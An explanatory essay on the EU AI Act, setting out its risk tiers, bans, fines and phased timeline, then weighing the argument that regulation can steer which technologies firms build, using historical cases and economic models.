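# The EU AI Act and the argument that regulation can steer technology

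## The AI Act and the claim that law can steer technology

The Artificial Intelligence Act is a European Union law that sets rules for selling and using AI systems across the EU. The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed it in April 2021. The European Parliament and the Council, in which national governments sit, signed it in June 2024. It entered into force on 1 August 2024, but most of its duties apply in stages after that date. The legal scholar Nathalie Smuha, in *Introductory Note to Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. & Council*, traces the Act back to 2018, when the Commission was preparing ethics guidelines and planned no new regulation. The Commission changed course after its own expert group pointed out gaps in existing law, civil society organisations demanded binding duties and some companies asked for legal certainty. Parliament and the Council have since amended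 the Act through the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), in force since July 2026.

Defenders of the Act argue that it can do much more than make products safe. They say that without rules, companies build whatever is technically possible as soon as it is profitable, and that law can redirect this effort toward uses a society accepts. Steering here means changing which technologies and uses companies develop, rather than how much they innovate.

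The Act's statement of purpose is more mixed. Article 1, as reprinted in Springlex's *Artificial intelligence act* (2024), aims to "improve the functioning of the internal market" and "promote the uptake of human ...". It then adds "a high level of protection" for health, safety and fundamental rights, including democracy, the rule of law and environmental protection, and lastly support for innovation. The market comes first partly because the EU passed the Act mainly under its treaty power to harmonise national rules. As Smuha explains, the EU also feared that member states would write their own AI laws and split the European market. The Act therefore restricts companies and stops national governments from restricting them further, unless its text allows it. Among the recitals (the numbered explanations that precede the articles), recital 8 comes closest to the steering claim, since its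 stated aims include public and private bodies "creating AI systems in line with Union values".

### Who must do what

Under the Act, a provider is the firm that develops an AI system and puts it on the market, and a deployer is the organisation that uses it, such as a bank, hospital or school. A provider in California has the same duties as one in Lyon if it sells its system in the EU or intends the system's output to be used there. The duties of providers and deployers depend on the risk of the particular use, which is why Smuha calls the Act product safety legislation at heart.

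The heaviest treatment falls on prohibited practices, uses of AI that the Act bans outright. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists nine:

- harmful manipulation;
- exploiting people's vulnerabilities;
- social scoring;
- predicting crime from a person's profile;
- scraping faces from the internet or security cameras to build recognition databases;
- emotion recognition in workplaces and schools;
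- sorting people by biometric data to infer traits such as religion or sexual orientation;
- live facial recognition and similar identification by police in public places, with exceptions;
- since 2 December 2026, systems that generate sexual images of people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material.

Providers may not sell such systems and deployers may not use them. Nobody checks a product against the list before it goes on sale. National market surveillance authorities, which each country appoints to police the Act, step in afterwards, and anyone who suspects a breach can complain to them. Article 99, as amended, caps the fine at €35 million or 7% of the offender's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Chapter XII*).

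The Act allows high-risk systems only if they meet a set of duties. A system is high-risk if it is a product, or a safety component of a product, that already needs an outside check under EU product law, as many medical devices do. It is also high-risk if it serves one of the uses listed in Annex III, which cover eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services such as credit and public benefits, law enforcement, migration, and justice and elections.

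Before selling a high-risk system, the provider must set up a risk management process, control the quality of its data, write technical documentation and build in automatic logs. It must also give deployers usable information, provide for human oversight, and make the system accurate, robust and secure. The system must then pass a conformity assessment, which checks that it meets these requirements, often without an outside inspector. According to recital 43 of the 2026 amendment, biometric systems are the only ones in Annex III for which outside assessment bodies currently have a role. Other Annex III providers assess themselves, while AI inside regulated products goes through the procedure already required by the product law. Providers that follow harmonised European standards are presumed to comply. National authorities take over after the sale, and fines for breaking these duties can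 reach €15 million or 3% of turnover.

Deployers have duties as well. Public bodies, private firms that provide public services, and companies that use AI to score credit or price life and health insurance must assess how a high-risk system will affect fundamental rights before they use it.

Under Article 6, reprinted in Eduverse's *Classification of high-risk AI systems*, a provider can decide that its own Annex III system is exempt from the high-risk tier because it poses no significant risk. This may apply, for instance, if the system performs only a narrow procedural task or prepares material for a human assessment. The provider must document that judgment and register the system. A system that profiles people can never be exempt.

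Transparency duties apply where people might mistake a machine for a person or a fake for a recording. Providers of chatbots must make sure users know they are talking to AI, and providers of systems that generate images, sound, video or text must mark the output as artificial. Where emotion recognition is legal, deployers must tell the people they subject to it. National authorities enforce these duties, and fines have the same ceiling of €15 million or 3% of turnover. A product can be subject to both the transparency duties and the high-risk duties, for example if it is a chatbot that also grades exams.

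Lawmakers added general-purpose AI models, which can do many different tasks and underlie chatbots, to the 2021 proposal after ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. Providers of these models must keep technical documentation, comply with EU copyright law and publish a summary of the training content. If a model poses what the Act calls systemic risk, roughly the risk of large-scale harm from the most capable models, its provider must also evaluate it, test it with simulated attacks, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and secure it against intruders. The Commission itself checks compliance through its AI Office, and Article 101 sets the maximum fine at €15 million or 3% of turnover, whichever is higher. The 2026 amendment also gave the AI Office sole charge of most AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, and of AI within the very largest online platforms and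 search engines.

All other systems, which the Commission says make up most AI, face no specific requirements. Providers and deployers of any system must still take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI, and they may sign up to voluntary codes.

The maximum fine for a small firm is the lower of the two figures, while for a large firm it is the higher. A start-up with a turnover of €2 million therefore risks at most €140,000 for a banned practice, while a company with a turnover of €10 billion risks up to €700 million.

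### The dates now in force

The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives the schedule after the amendment.

| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Definitions, AI literacy duty and the first eight bans |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for general-purpose AI models; deadline for member states to name authorities and set penalties |
| 2 August 2026 | Transparency duties; enforcement of the rules already applying |
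| 2 December 2026 | Ban on systems generating non-consensual sexual deepfakes or child sexual abuse material; marking duty for generative systems on sale before August 2026 |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties for Annex III uses |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties for AI in regulated products |

The high-risk duties for Annex III uses were due to apply in August 2026, but lawmakers postponed them because standards and national authorities were not ready. As of December 2026, then, the most detailed part of the Act does not yet bind anyone. Anything companies have done to comply with it so far has been in anticipation, which limits what any study of its effects can show.

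The later dates also come with a large exemption. A high-risk system already on the market when the duties begin is exempt from them until its design changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design has not changed.

### A tutoring program under the Act

Under the AI Act, a company that sells schools a program for teaching fractions is the provider, and a school that uses it is the deployer. The rules that apply to the program depend on what else it does.

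Article 5 of the AI Act, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, bans AI that infers emotions in educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. Without such a reason, a school cannot use software that watches pupils through a webcam and infers from their faces that they are bored or anxious, even with good intentions and parental approval. EPALE, the EU's platform for adult learning, reports the Commission's reasoning that the technology can be intrusive and discriminatory, and can affect pupils' and teachers' privacy, dignity and freedom of thought. Recital 18 defines emotion recognition as working from biometric data, such as a face or a voice, and excludes physical states such as fatigue. The ban therefore seems not to cover a program that guesses from the content of a pupil's typed answers that the pupil is discouraged.

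Annex III of the AI Act lists as high-risk those systems that evaluate learning outcomes, "including when those outcomes are used to steer the learning process". The examples in the European Commission's *Education and vocational training* guidance show that adapting lessons to a pupil is not enough by itself to make a program high-risk. A learning assistant is high-risk if teachers use its end-of-unit reports in deciding final grades. So is a tool that recommends to the school whether a pupil belongs in a beginner or an advanced class. But a learning companion that changes the pace and format of lessons for pupils with dyslexia or ADHD falls outside the category, because it is not intended to determine grades or assess learning.

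That line could still change. *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, from the Future of Privacy Forum, a data policy think tank, reports that the Commission's guidelines on classification were still a draft in July 2026.

If the program does feed into grades, the company must set up risk management, data checks, logs and documentation, and then assess its own conformity. A state school must assess the program's effect on fundamental rights before using it. These duties start on 2 December 2027. Who supervises the company depends on who made the underlying model. The AI Office supervises a large AI developer that sells a tutor built on its own general-purpose model, while a national authority supervises a small firm that builds the same tutor on somebody else's model.

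If the provider also removes the grading, the program only explains fractions and corrects mistakes. The provider must still make sure pupils know they are dealing with AI, and may have to label any speech or text the program generates as AI-generated. The provider has little else to do. The model developer is responsible for documenting the underlying model.

The Act could steer technology by placing very different burdens on different designs of the same product. A company that wants to sell in Europe has a strong reason to drop the camera and a weaker one to keep its reports out of the gradebook. Keeping them out might protect pupils from opaque grading. But because the Act classifies a system by the use its provider intends, the company might change only the description in its sales brochure, and outsiders may not be able to tell the difference.

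### Three claims inside one argument

The steering argument combines three claims, and each of them could be false while the others are true:

1. Without rules, companies build profitable uses of AI whatever their social cost.
2. Rules change which uses companies build.
3. The innovation lost is worth what society gains.

The claim about unregulated companies resembles the technological imperative, the doctrine that what can technically be done ought to be, must be or will be done, but it adds profit as the motive. The claim would fail if something other than the Act already prevented harmful uses. Schools might refuse to buy an emotion-reading tutor, for example, or privacy law might already block it. The ban would then forbid a product that hardly anyone was going to make, and the Act would deserve little credit for its absence. Testing the claim requires looking for uses that were feasible,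 profitable and unregulated, and checking whether companies built them.

Even if companies would have built the emotion-reading tutor, a law against it would not necessarily move their effort to something useful. They might ignore the law, relabel the product, sell it outside Europe, or drop it without replacing it. Dropping a harmful product is a gain, but steering is also supposed to move engineers and money into something better. Evidence of steering therefore has to show a change in the mix of products, patents or investment, not just a fall in the total.

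The claim that the Act is worth having is the hardest to settle, because it requires putting a price on things that have no market. Economists can estimate what a company spends on documentation and, with more difficulty, the value of products that never appeared. But there is no agreed figure for the value of keeping software that analyzes children's faces out of classrooms. Two people could therefore accept every measured effect of the Act and still disagree about its worth.

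Part of that disagreement is about what "socially acceptable" means. Lawmakers used a fairly definite standard, under which a use is acceptable if it respects people's safety and the rights in the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights. This is different from popularity, since rights exist in part to protect people from things a majority would happily accept. For example, the Act bans tutoring software that detects boredom, even though parents might love it. Many people dislike dealing with a chatbot when they call their bank, but the Act permits this if the chatbot is disclosed.

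The Act's standard also differs from economic efficiency. Economists call a rule efficient if it maximizes total gains minus total losses, including externalities, which are harms or benefits to people outside a transaction. By that measure, emotion-reading in schools would be acceptable if the gains in learning outweighed pupils' loss of privacy. The Act bans it whatever the benefits, except for medical and safety uses. Benefits do count in the lower, high-risk tier, where Article 7 requires the Commission to consider their size and likelihood when deciding whether to add a use to the list. A study that finds the Act's financial costs larger than its financial returns would therefore count against its efficiency, but would not by itself show that the Act failed to protect rights.

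### Who makes the argument, and who rejects it

Margrethe Vestager set out the official case in Open Forum's *Understanding Europe's approach to AI* while she was in charge of EU digital policy. The essay opens with two uses of facial recognition. A project in Poznań uses it to help children with profound disabilities interact with the people around them, and officials in Beijing use it to follow citizens through their day. Because the technology is the same, Vestager concludes that law should regulate its uses, with obligations that grow with the risk and bans on uses that go against fundamental values. This is nearly a pure form of the argument that law can steer technology, but the examples are weak evidence for it because both uses already existed. The Polish project came about without the AI Act, and the Act does not govern police work in Beijing.

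Vestager responds to the charge that such control deters innovation by saying that AI will not reach its potential unless people trust it, and that "trust serves as an engine of innovation". The Commission gives the same reason for the Act on its website. Magnus Brunner, the commissioner for internal affairs and migration, repeated it in April 2026 in an interview for Axios' *Inside Europe's AI playbook*, calling the Act's rules "guardrails" and denying that regulation is the enemy of innovation. He also argued that the Act provides certainty, because Europe has one AI law for 450 million people while companies in the United States face different rules in different states. He conceded that Europe has to learn from the Americans on flexibility and innovation.

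This defence is narrower than the steering argument it usually accompanies. Trust and certainty are reasons to expect more adoption and investment, so they are relevant to how much the Act slows innovation, but they give little reason to think companies will build different things. These benefits are also predictions, and neither Vestager nor Brunner offers a measurement to support them. Researchers can test the trust argument by checking whether the Act makes European buyers take up AI more readily.

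Smuha expects the Act to shape AI's uptake in Europe and beyond, and notes that other countries are already studying its structure, either to copy it or depart from it. Smuha is more cautious about the Act's effect on industry, writing that it "remains to be seen".

The Act's opponents disagree with one another. American technology executives and officials call Europe's digital laws burdensome and harmful to their companies, and some European critics argue that the innovation lost to the Act outweighs any benefit it can bring. Others consider the Act far too weak for the risks it addresses. Smuha regards both this objection and the complaint about burdens as valid concerns. Still others doubt that a law can steer technology at all, and expect companies to relabel, relocate or wait for the next postponement.

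## Does everything that is possible and profitable get built?

The first claim in the steering argument is that unregulated companies build whatever pays. This often rests on an older and stronger claim, the technological imperative, which can mean that whatever can be built ought to be built, must be built or will be built. People switch between these three readings, though they have very different consequences for a law like the AI Act.

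### Ought, must and will

The planning theorist Hasan Ozbekhan gave the moral reading its slogan in 1968 with *The Triumph of Technology*, subtitled "'Can' Implies 'Ought'". The phrase reverses a familiar principle of ethics, that nobody has a duty to do the impossible. If "can" implies "ought", feasibility is itself a reason to act, and a school that could track its pupils' attention by camera would have to justify not doing so. Ozbekhan wanted planners instead to settle their norms first and then judge what is feasible by those norms, which is close to what the Act's defenders think the law does.

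The "must" reading is more practical. As the political theorist Langdon Winner explains it in *Autonomous Technology* (1977), a technology works only if people rearrange their surroundings to suit it. Cars need fuel, repair shops and highways, and heart transplants created a need for donor hearts. This necessity is real, but it begins only after someone has chosen the technology, so it doesn't settle whether to choose it. It does explain why the choice can commit a society to far more than it expected.

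The last reading, that what can be done will be done, matters most here. The French politician Jacques Soustelle said of the atomic bomb that since it was possible, it was necessary. The sociologist Jacques Ellul, who quoted the remark, is the best-known theorist of this view. He thought that once conditions were ripe, almost anyone who attacked a technical problem would solve it, so individual inventors hardly mattered. But as Winner points out, Ellul granted that any particular technique could stall. In his view, only techniques as a whole advanced without limit, and only if people failed to "pull themselves together", as he more or less put it, and assert themselves.

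Winner accepted that much technical change happens with little conscious guidance, but denied that it has to. In MIT Technology Review's *Prophets of Inevitability* (1998), he argued that engineers, corporate planners and other interested parties shape technologies, from telecommunications networks down to the details of a microchip. He also warned that if everyone thinks a trend is inescapable, nobody resists it, and the belief comes true. The historian Melvin Kranzberg, in *Technology and History*, called the idea of autonomous technology an intellectual cliché and listed Winner beside Ellul as a source of it. That seems unfair, since Winner offered to agree with any reader's list of truly voluntary changes. Technology and Society's *Is the AI “Revolution” the Latest Example of Technological Change Driving History?* complains that virtually every influential American who speaks about AI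 still describes it as an independent force acting on society.

Defenders of the AI Act have a particular reason not to call technological development inevitable, because they cannot consistently also claim that Parliament has redirected it. If it were inevitable, emotion-reading cameras would reach European classrooms despite the ban, and a law could at most help people live with them. Ellul's version is not much more useful to them. It allows that a ban might keep out one product, but implies that the ban would not change technology's overall direction, as steering requires.

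Ellul's exception leaves room for law, since passing a law is one way for people to assert themselves. But "inevitable unless somebody stops it" is a much weaker claim than "inevitable", and it needs an explanation of why companies would build harmful things when nobody stops them. Economics offers an explanation that does not depend on any doctrine about technology.

### A weaker claim that would be enough

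The economic version says nothing about what technology wants or where history is going. It needs five premises:

1. A product is technically feasible.
2. Customers will pay more for it than it costs to make and sell.
3. Much of the harm is an externality, so it does not reduce the seller's profit.
4. Many firms are able to build the product, and at least one is willing.
5. No other pressure, such as a lawsuit or a boycott, would cost that firm more than it stands to earn.

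If all five hold, somebody builds the product, even when the total harm outweighs the total gains. Nudification apps, which turn ordinary photographs into fake nudes, are a clear example. The customer pays, the seller profits, and the person in the photograph bears the harm. An emotion-reading tutor is a less clear case, because the school that buys it is supposed to care about the pupils who have to live with it.

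The claim about externalities has support well beyond AI. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a UCLA Law Review article that draws on some forty years of environmental and safety regulation, says that the benefits of an innovation are typically immediate and concrete and go to identifiable people, while its harms are delayed, diffuse and shared. The philosopher Andrew Feenberg argues more bluntly in his essay *Momentum* that companies pursue short-term profit and nobody earns stock options for protecting future generations, so governments have to look after values that no business is paid to serve.

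Simple arithmetic supports the premise about willing sellers. Suppose 100 firms could build a product and each has only a 3% chance of being willing. If they decide independently, the chance that all of them decline is 0.97^100, or about 5%. So there is about a 95% chance that at least one firm will build it, even though nearly all of them are scrupulous.

Two facts weaken the economic claim. First, firms do not decide independently. They have the same customers, hire from the same universities and answer to the same courts, so whatever deters one tends to deter the others. Second, one willing seller is enough for a product to exist but not to make it widespread, and an obscure website with a thousand users does less harm than the same feature on a phone that millions of people own. The claim therefore predicts that harmful products will exist somewhere, but is much less informative about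 how many people they will reach.

### What stops products without a new law

Many feasible AI systems are never built or are abandoned early. In *To Build or Not to Build?*, Chappidi and Singh (2026) reviewed about 160 academic, journalistic and industry sources to find out why organisations decide against building AI systems or abandon them. They sorted the reasons into six groups: ethical concerns, feedback or resistance from the people affected, technical problems during development, changes within the organisation, lack of money or skills, and law. Many of the reasons are mundane. For example, the developers cannot measure what they want to predict, the dataset is too small, the client does not want the product, or the staff in a pilot project ignore it. Chappidi and Singh also found a mixture of motives, many of them unrelated to ethics, in real cases from a database of AI incidents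 and a survey of practitioners.

This is good evidence against the idea that feasible things get built automatically. It is weaker evidence against the economic claim, because most of these obstacles stop products that do not work or do not sell, which the claim does not cover. Stronger evidence against it would show that something other than regulation reliably stops products that work, sell and harm outsiders.

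Liability sometimes turns external harm into a cost for the seller, by letting victims sue for the full amount. But the victims have to know that they were harmed, trace the harm to a product, and find a seller with enough money to pay. A pupil whom software wrongly marked as inattentive for a year would struggle at each step. Chappidi and Singh count liability, data protection and intellectual property among the legal reasons for abandoning AI. Europe already had laws in these areas before the AI Act, so the Act should be compared with those laws rather than with an absence of rules.

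Concern for reputation restrains well-known firms, and mainly from harms that their customers mind. It is a weak restraint when customers want a product that hurts somebody else. Professional norms can be stronger, because a doctor who ignores them may lose the right to practise. Most software developers don't need a licence, but they can refuse to work on a project, and Chappidi and Singh's list also includes employee resistance. All these pressures affect large, visible companies more than small, anonymous ones. This helps because large companies reach the most people, but the pressures have little effect on a single willing seller.

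*Transformative AGI by 2043 is &lt;1% likely* (2023) lists technologies that people could have used but did not: biological weapons since about the 1940s, nuclear power since the 1970s, human cloning since the 1990s, genetic tests sold directly to Americans from 2013 to 2017, and the editing of inheritable human genes since about 2017. It attributes such cases to safety concerns, cultural taboos and chance, without separating out the role of law. Still, the list shows that societies can leave profitable possibilities unused for decades.

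Nuclear power was held back, but that does not show that holding it back was wise. *Social Control of Technological Risks* puts the toll of the Chernobyl disaster at roughly 35 early deaths and about 4,000 projected premature deaths from cancer. By comparison, it estimates that coal-fired power caused 13,200 deaths from respiratory illness in the United States in 2010 alone. To the extent that fear of reactors kept coal plants running, holding nuclear power back led to more deaths.

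The causes are easier to identify for two other technologies. One is the household refrigerator, which could have burned natural gas instead of using an electric motor. According to Winner's 1998 essay, the electric design prevailed because the power industry influenced consumers' choices. A feasible product therefore lost out for reasons other than law. But one commercial interest simply beat another, and gas refrigerators might have served the public just as well, so this is not an example of a market filtering out something harmful.

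In the early twentieth century, law kept London from having a unified electricity supply like Chicago's. Thomas Hughes compares the two cities in *From Deterministic Dynamos to Seamless-Web Systems* (1991). Chicago had a single system fed by several large power stations. Greater London had 65 utilities and 70 generating stations, which between them used 10 different frequencies and 24 voltage levels for distribution. Costs were high and people used little electricity. British engineers were as good as their rivals and could buy the same equipment. Hughes found that the difference came from a series of Acts of Parliament, from 1882 onwards, that kept electrical systems within local government boundaries so that parishes and counties could regulate them or buy them out. In *We Get the Technology We Deserve*, a 1980s interview in American Heritage, he describes this as a culture protecting institutions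 it valued.

Parliament therefore steered a technology that was both feasible and profitable elsewhere. Londoners still got electricity, but in a form that suited local democracy and made their bills higher. The engineers' professional body complained at the time about "arbitrary boundaries, mostly of medieval ecclesiastical origin". Whether this trade-off was worthwhile is the kind of question people now ask about the AI Act.

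### "If we don't, somebody else will"

Competition can make even reluctant firms act as though development were inevitable. Suppose two companies are each considering building an emotion-reading tutor, and neither much likes the idea. If one expects the other to build it, holding back would lose the sale without protecting any pupils, since the rival's cameras would film them anyway. If it expects the other to hold back, it can win the whole market by building. Building is more profitable in either case, so both build, though both might have preferred that neither did.

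This is a reason to regulate, as long as the rule binds every competitor. The AI Act can do so within the EU market because it also covers foreign providers. No such authority exists between countries, and many politicians see international competition as a reason not to regulate. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, the legal scholar Gilad Abiri (2025) calls this the "Regulation Sacrifice", the belief that a country should put off safety rules until it has won the race for advanced AI. Senator Ted Cruz, for example, said in 2025 that the way to beat China was to out-innovate it rather than burden developers with "European-style regulations". Abiri finds a milder form of the same thinking in China, where the final 2023 rules for generative AI dropped the draft's general licensing requirement but kept security assessments and strict controls on content.

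Abiri argues that the sacrifice makes sense only if three assumptions hold. Speed gained now must turn into a lasting lead, regulation must slow developers enough to matter, and reaching the frontier first must bring more security than hasty deployment destroys. Most of the hard evidence concerns the first assumption. In January 2024 the best American model was 9.3% ahead of the best Chinese one on Chatbot Arena, a ranking based on users' votes, and by February 2025 it was 1.7% ahead. The gap narrowed even though the United States had about ten times as much AI computing capacity and, in 2024, $109 billion of private AI investment against China's $9.3 billion. Methods spread through open models, published research, and researchers who change jobs.

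These figures come from one leaderboard in early 2025, but it is still true that a lead of only months is not worth the longer-lasting risks. Fast copying is also a problem for Abiri's argument, because if capabilities spread within months, one country's restraint will not keep them out of the world for long. Abiri concludes that the only way to win is not to play, but that would require several countries to stop playing, and international agreements so far offer little hope of that. By Abiri's own account, the only binding commitment in the 2023 Bletchley Declaration on AI safety was to meet again.

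The race argument also applies very unevenly to the AI Act. It has some force against duties on the most capable general-purpose models, where delay might reduce Europe's influence or security, but almost none against most of the bans. If schools elsewhere install cameras that read emotions, French schools do not fall behind in anything they value, and their pupils are no worse off.

### When firms pay for safety

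Rivals in a race may compete to be safer if customers punish accidents. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, builds a mathematical model of when this happens. Tsoy assumes that one company provides a language model and several competing firms build products on it. In Tsoy's example, the firms are travel agencies whose chatbot might give customers bad legal advice about cancelling a booking. The agencies bear the lost reputation or fines from such accidents, and the provider does not.

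The game has four stages:

1. The provider decides how much to spend on safety training, which benefits every firm.
2. It bargains with each firm over the fee for using the model.
3. Each firm decides how much extra safety training to buy for its own version.
4. The firms compete for customers.

At each stage everyone maximises profit, knowing how the later stages will go.

More training data means fewer accidents, with diminishing returns. In a simple case of Tsoy's formula, accidents cost a firm bA/S, where S is the total safety of its chatbot, b is how heavily accidents weigh on its costs, and A is how strongly a change in costs affects its profit. One more unit of safety therefore saves the firm about bA/S². The firm buys safety until that saving equals λ, the price of one more unit, which happens at S = √(bA/λ). If the provider has already supplied part of that amount, the firm buys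 only the rest.

In the model, firms invest in safety because accidents carry a penalty, b. If b falls to a quarter of its value and nothing else changes, the firm aims for half as much safety, and if b is zero it invests in none. Harm to strangers who cannot sue, complain or take their business elsewhere adds little to b, so the model reproduces the externality problem. The problem is smaller when the victims are customers, because they can take their business elsewhere.

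Competition leads each firm to spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's combined profit, because a safer chatbot lowers the firm's costs and lets it take business from its rivals. Measured against what Tsoy calls "market welfare", which adds consumers' gains from the product to profits, firms overspend only when competition is intense. If their products are moderately similar (0.5 on the model's scale from 0 to 1), they overspend only if there are at least eight of them. Neither measure counts the harm that accidents do to consumers, so "overspending" here does not mean that the public gets more safety than it needs. Competition also reduces profits, which can leave firms with less reason to invest at all.

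The provider has the opposite problem, because its safety work helps every firm but it has to bargain for its reward and gets only part of the value. Suppose it has half the bargaining power, charges a flat subscription and faces fairly steep diminishing returns (an exponent of one half in the model). Tsoy's equations then imply that, while the firms are still adding safety of their own, the provider buys only a quarter of the safety data that would be best for the industry as a whole. This mostly causes waste, because each firm separately pays for work the provider could have done once for all of them.

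Tsoy then adds a minimum standard. A standard for the firms has no effect if it is below the level they would have chosen anyway. Above that level it makes the products safer, but it may reduce profits, and if it is very strict the firms may stop using AI. A moderate standard for the provider raises the industry's profits by cutting the duplicated work, but the firms reduce their own efforts by the same amount, so the finished chatbot is no safer until the standard exceeds the level they were aiming for. A very strict one may drive the provider out of the market. Subsidies avoid the loss of profit, but taxpayers pay for them.

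Theorists disagree even on the direction of the effect. Tsoy notes that in an earlier model by Laufer and colleagues, with a single provider and a single firm, weak safety rules backfired and lowered investment. This does not happen in Tsoy's model. The difference comes from assumptions about costs and bargaining that nobody has yet checked against real AI companies. Tsoy also assumes perfect enforcement and leaves out catastrophic risks, which are the reason for the Act's strictest duties on general-purpose models. The model covers how carefully firms make a useful product, so it has little bearing on products such as nudification apps, where the harm is the service being sold.

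### Why timing matters

Even a well-designed rule can come at the wrong time. Hughes's idea of technological momentum partly supports both Ellul and Winner. While a technology is young, people can still decide what it will be. As it grows, it acquires investors, trained staff, suppliers and habits that make it harder to redirect. Feenberg's example is the American car. Once people had built distant suburbs and dismantled their bus and trolley lines, going back to public transport was no longer practical in most cities, although the original choice had not been inevitable.

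Momentum affects inventors as well. In the *American Heritage* interview, Hughes says that large companies mostly want improvements to what they already make, and mentions an inventor whose employer paid for him to leave and set up on his own, away from its bureaucracy. This suggests that regulators will find it hard to get an established industry to invent something quite different.

Regulating a technology early is also hard, as David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, explained in 1980. In the early stages, when people can still control a technology, they do not know enough about its harmful effects to justify controlling it. By the time the effects are apparent, "control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, 2018, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*). The AI Act has already illustrated the early half of this dilemma, because lawmakers did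 not foresee general-purpose models in the first draft and had to add them later.

Collingridge did not conclude that control was hopeless. Genus and Stirling list the suggested remedies, including keeping several technical options open, choosing designs that tolerate mistakes, and preferring many small units to a few large ones that depend on specialised infrastructure. Such flexibility costs money. London's 70 small power stations were nearly the opposite of a single large system, and their customers paid the extra cost.

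The record since 1980 is better than the dilemma suggests. *Social Control of Technological Risks* argues that regulators have often managed new technologies well when the way they cause harm was familiar. For example, a new factory process may be hard to understand but emit well-understood chemicals. Regulators have also caught up after a technology was entrenched. They let millions of dirty cars onto the roads before making manufacturers clean them up, and tighter controls helped reduce annual American deaths from coal power from 23,600 in 2004 to 13,200 in 2010. These count as successes only because the damage in the meantime was not irreversible.

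The same article finds that control is hardest when the harm works in a new way, when it depends on how people and institutions respond, or when the technology is a broad and loosely defined capability. AI includes both hard and easier cases. A discriminatory credit-scoring system causes a familiar kind of harm, though by new means, and lawmakers can say in advance what they want from such a system. General-purpose models are an extremely broad and loosely defined capability. This favours the Act's method of regulating particular uses where it can, and suggests that its rules for general-purpose models will need revising more often.

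It also makes delay more harmful than it looks. Because the high-risk duties have been postponed and systems already on sale are exempt, companies have longer to sell products designed without those duties in mind, and schools and employers have longer to become dependent on those products.

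## How rules could redirect innovation or suppress it

A rule changes what companies build by changing which products are profitable. Suppose a company has the staff to build only one of two products. Product A would earn it 10 and cause 15 in harm to outsiders, while product B would earn it 8 and cause 1 in harm. The table shows which product the company builds without a rule and under three different rules. Costs are what it would spend to comply, and the last column is its earnings minus those costs and the harm.

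| Rule | A earns | B earns | The company builds | Result for society |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 8 | A | −5 |
| Cost of 3 on A only | 7 | 8 | B | 7 |
| Cost of 3 on both | 7 | 5 | A | −8 |
| Cost of 11 on A and 9 on B | −1 | −1 | Nothing | 0 |

The company switches to B only when the rule adds enough more to the cost of A than to the cost of B. If the rule adds the same cost to both, the company stays with A, and society suffers the harm and pays for the paperwork, which is the worst result in the table. Under the heaviest rule, the company offers neither product. Society is still 5 better off than with no rule, because A's harm was greater than its earnings, but it loses the 7 that B would have brought.

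A cost on A alone can also be too low. If it is 1, A still earns 9, so the company pays and continues with A. *Designing Innovation-Friendly Regulation* (Meyers and de Streel, 2026) describes a similar pattern, in which loose rules create paperwork without changing behaviour, stricter rules make innovation worthwhile, and rules that are too strict make companies leave the market. CERRE, a European think tank on regulation, published the paper, and Amazon, Microsoft and several national regulators supported the project.

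### What a rule needs in order to steer

The rule in the second row works because of three conditions, any of which can fail: lawmakers could tell A from B, the company had B as an alternative, and it expected someone to enforce the rule.

Real products are harder to tell apart, since the same facial recognition software can help a disabled child or track a citizen in Beijing. A definition that is too broad subjects B to the rules meant for A, and one that is too narrow lets A escape them. Herbosch (2026), who compares the Act with a proposed American moratorium on AI regulation, warns that both approaches risk covering too much or too little, and concludes that both fail to achieve their aims.

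Rules can redirect innovation only when an alternative exists. Meyers and de Streel argue that carbon pricing led to innovation because companies could turn to renewable energy, electrification and more efficient processes. Without such options, it would have been mostly a tax on economic activity. A ban on emotion-reading tutors still leaves developers something to sell, because schools can buy tutors that work from pupils' answers. Nudification apps have no acceptable version, so a ban on them can only suppress their development, as intended.

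Enforcement matters most for bans, because a company can ignore a ban and hope not to be caught. Suppose the law bans A, with a fine of 35, and a company that is caught keeps what it has earned. If the chance of being caught is p, A earns 10 − 35p on average, which is less than B's 8 once p exceeds 2/35, or about 6%. A good alternative makes enforcement easier. If B earned only 2, the company would switch only if it thought its chance of being caught was above about 23%.

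The 35 matches the AI Act's maximum fine of €35 million for a banned practice, but small firms face a lower maximum. A small firm with a turnover of €20 million risks at most 7% of that, or €1.4 million, which is less than the extra €2 million that A earns. The firm would not switch even if it were sure to be fined, so the authorities would have to take the product off the market.

The legal scholar Aziz Huq, in *The Geopolitics of Digital Regulation* (2025), doubts that the EU enforces its digital laws well enough. He argues that the EU can pass harsh laws easily because it has few large digital companies to object and leaves enforcement to national authorities. The first reason now looks overstated, since Meyers and de Streel link the Commission's recent proposals to simplify EU law to a growing view within Europe that regulation has gone too far. The second reason is stronger, at least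 for the AI Act's bans, which still depend largely on national authorities for enforcement.

### Steering research

Steering also has to affect products nobody has invented yet. Economists study this as directed technical change. *The Environment and Directed Technical Change* (Acemoglu, Aghion and colleagues, 2012) models an economy that makes goods from two kinds of input, one clean and one dirty. At the start of each period, every scientist chooses which kind of technology to work on. A successful scientist improves an existing machine by a fixed percentage and gets a one-period patent on it.

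Two forces influence which sector scientists choose. The market size effect draws them to the larger sector, where a better machine will sell more. The price effect draws them to the sector whose output is scarcer and therefore more expensive. If clean and dirty inputs can easily replace each other, the market size effect dominates and research goes to whichever technology is ahead. A dirty technology that starts out ahead therefore widens its lead until the environment collapses.

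A tax on the dirty input, a subsidy for clean research, or both can reverse this. The policy can be temporary, because once clean technology is far enough ahead, the market size effect favours it. Delay means the policy has to last longer. To take a simpler case than the model's, suppose dirty technology has a productivity of 100 and clean technology 50, and whichever one scientists work on improves by 10% a year. If the government moves scientists to clean technology at once, clean technology overtakes dirty in the eighth year. If the government waits five years, dirty technology reaches 161, and clean technology then needs another 13 years to overtake it.

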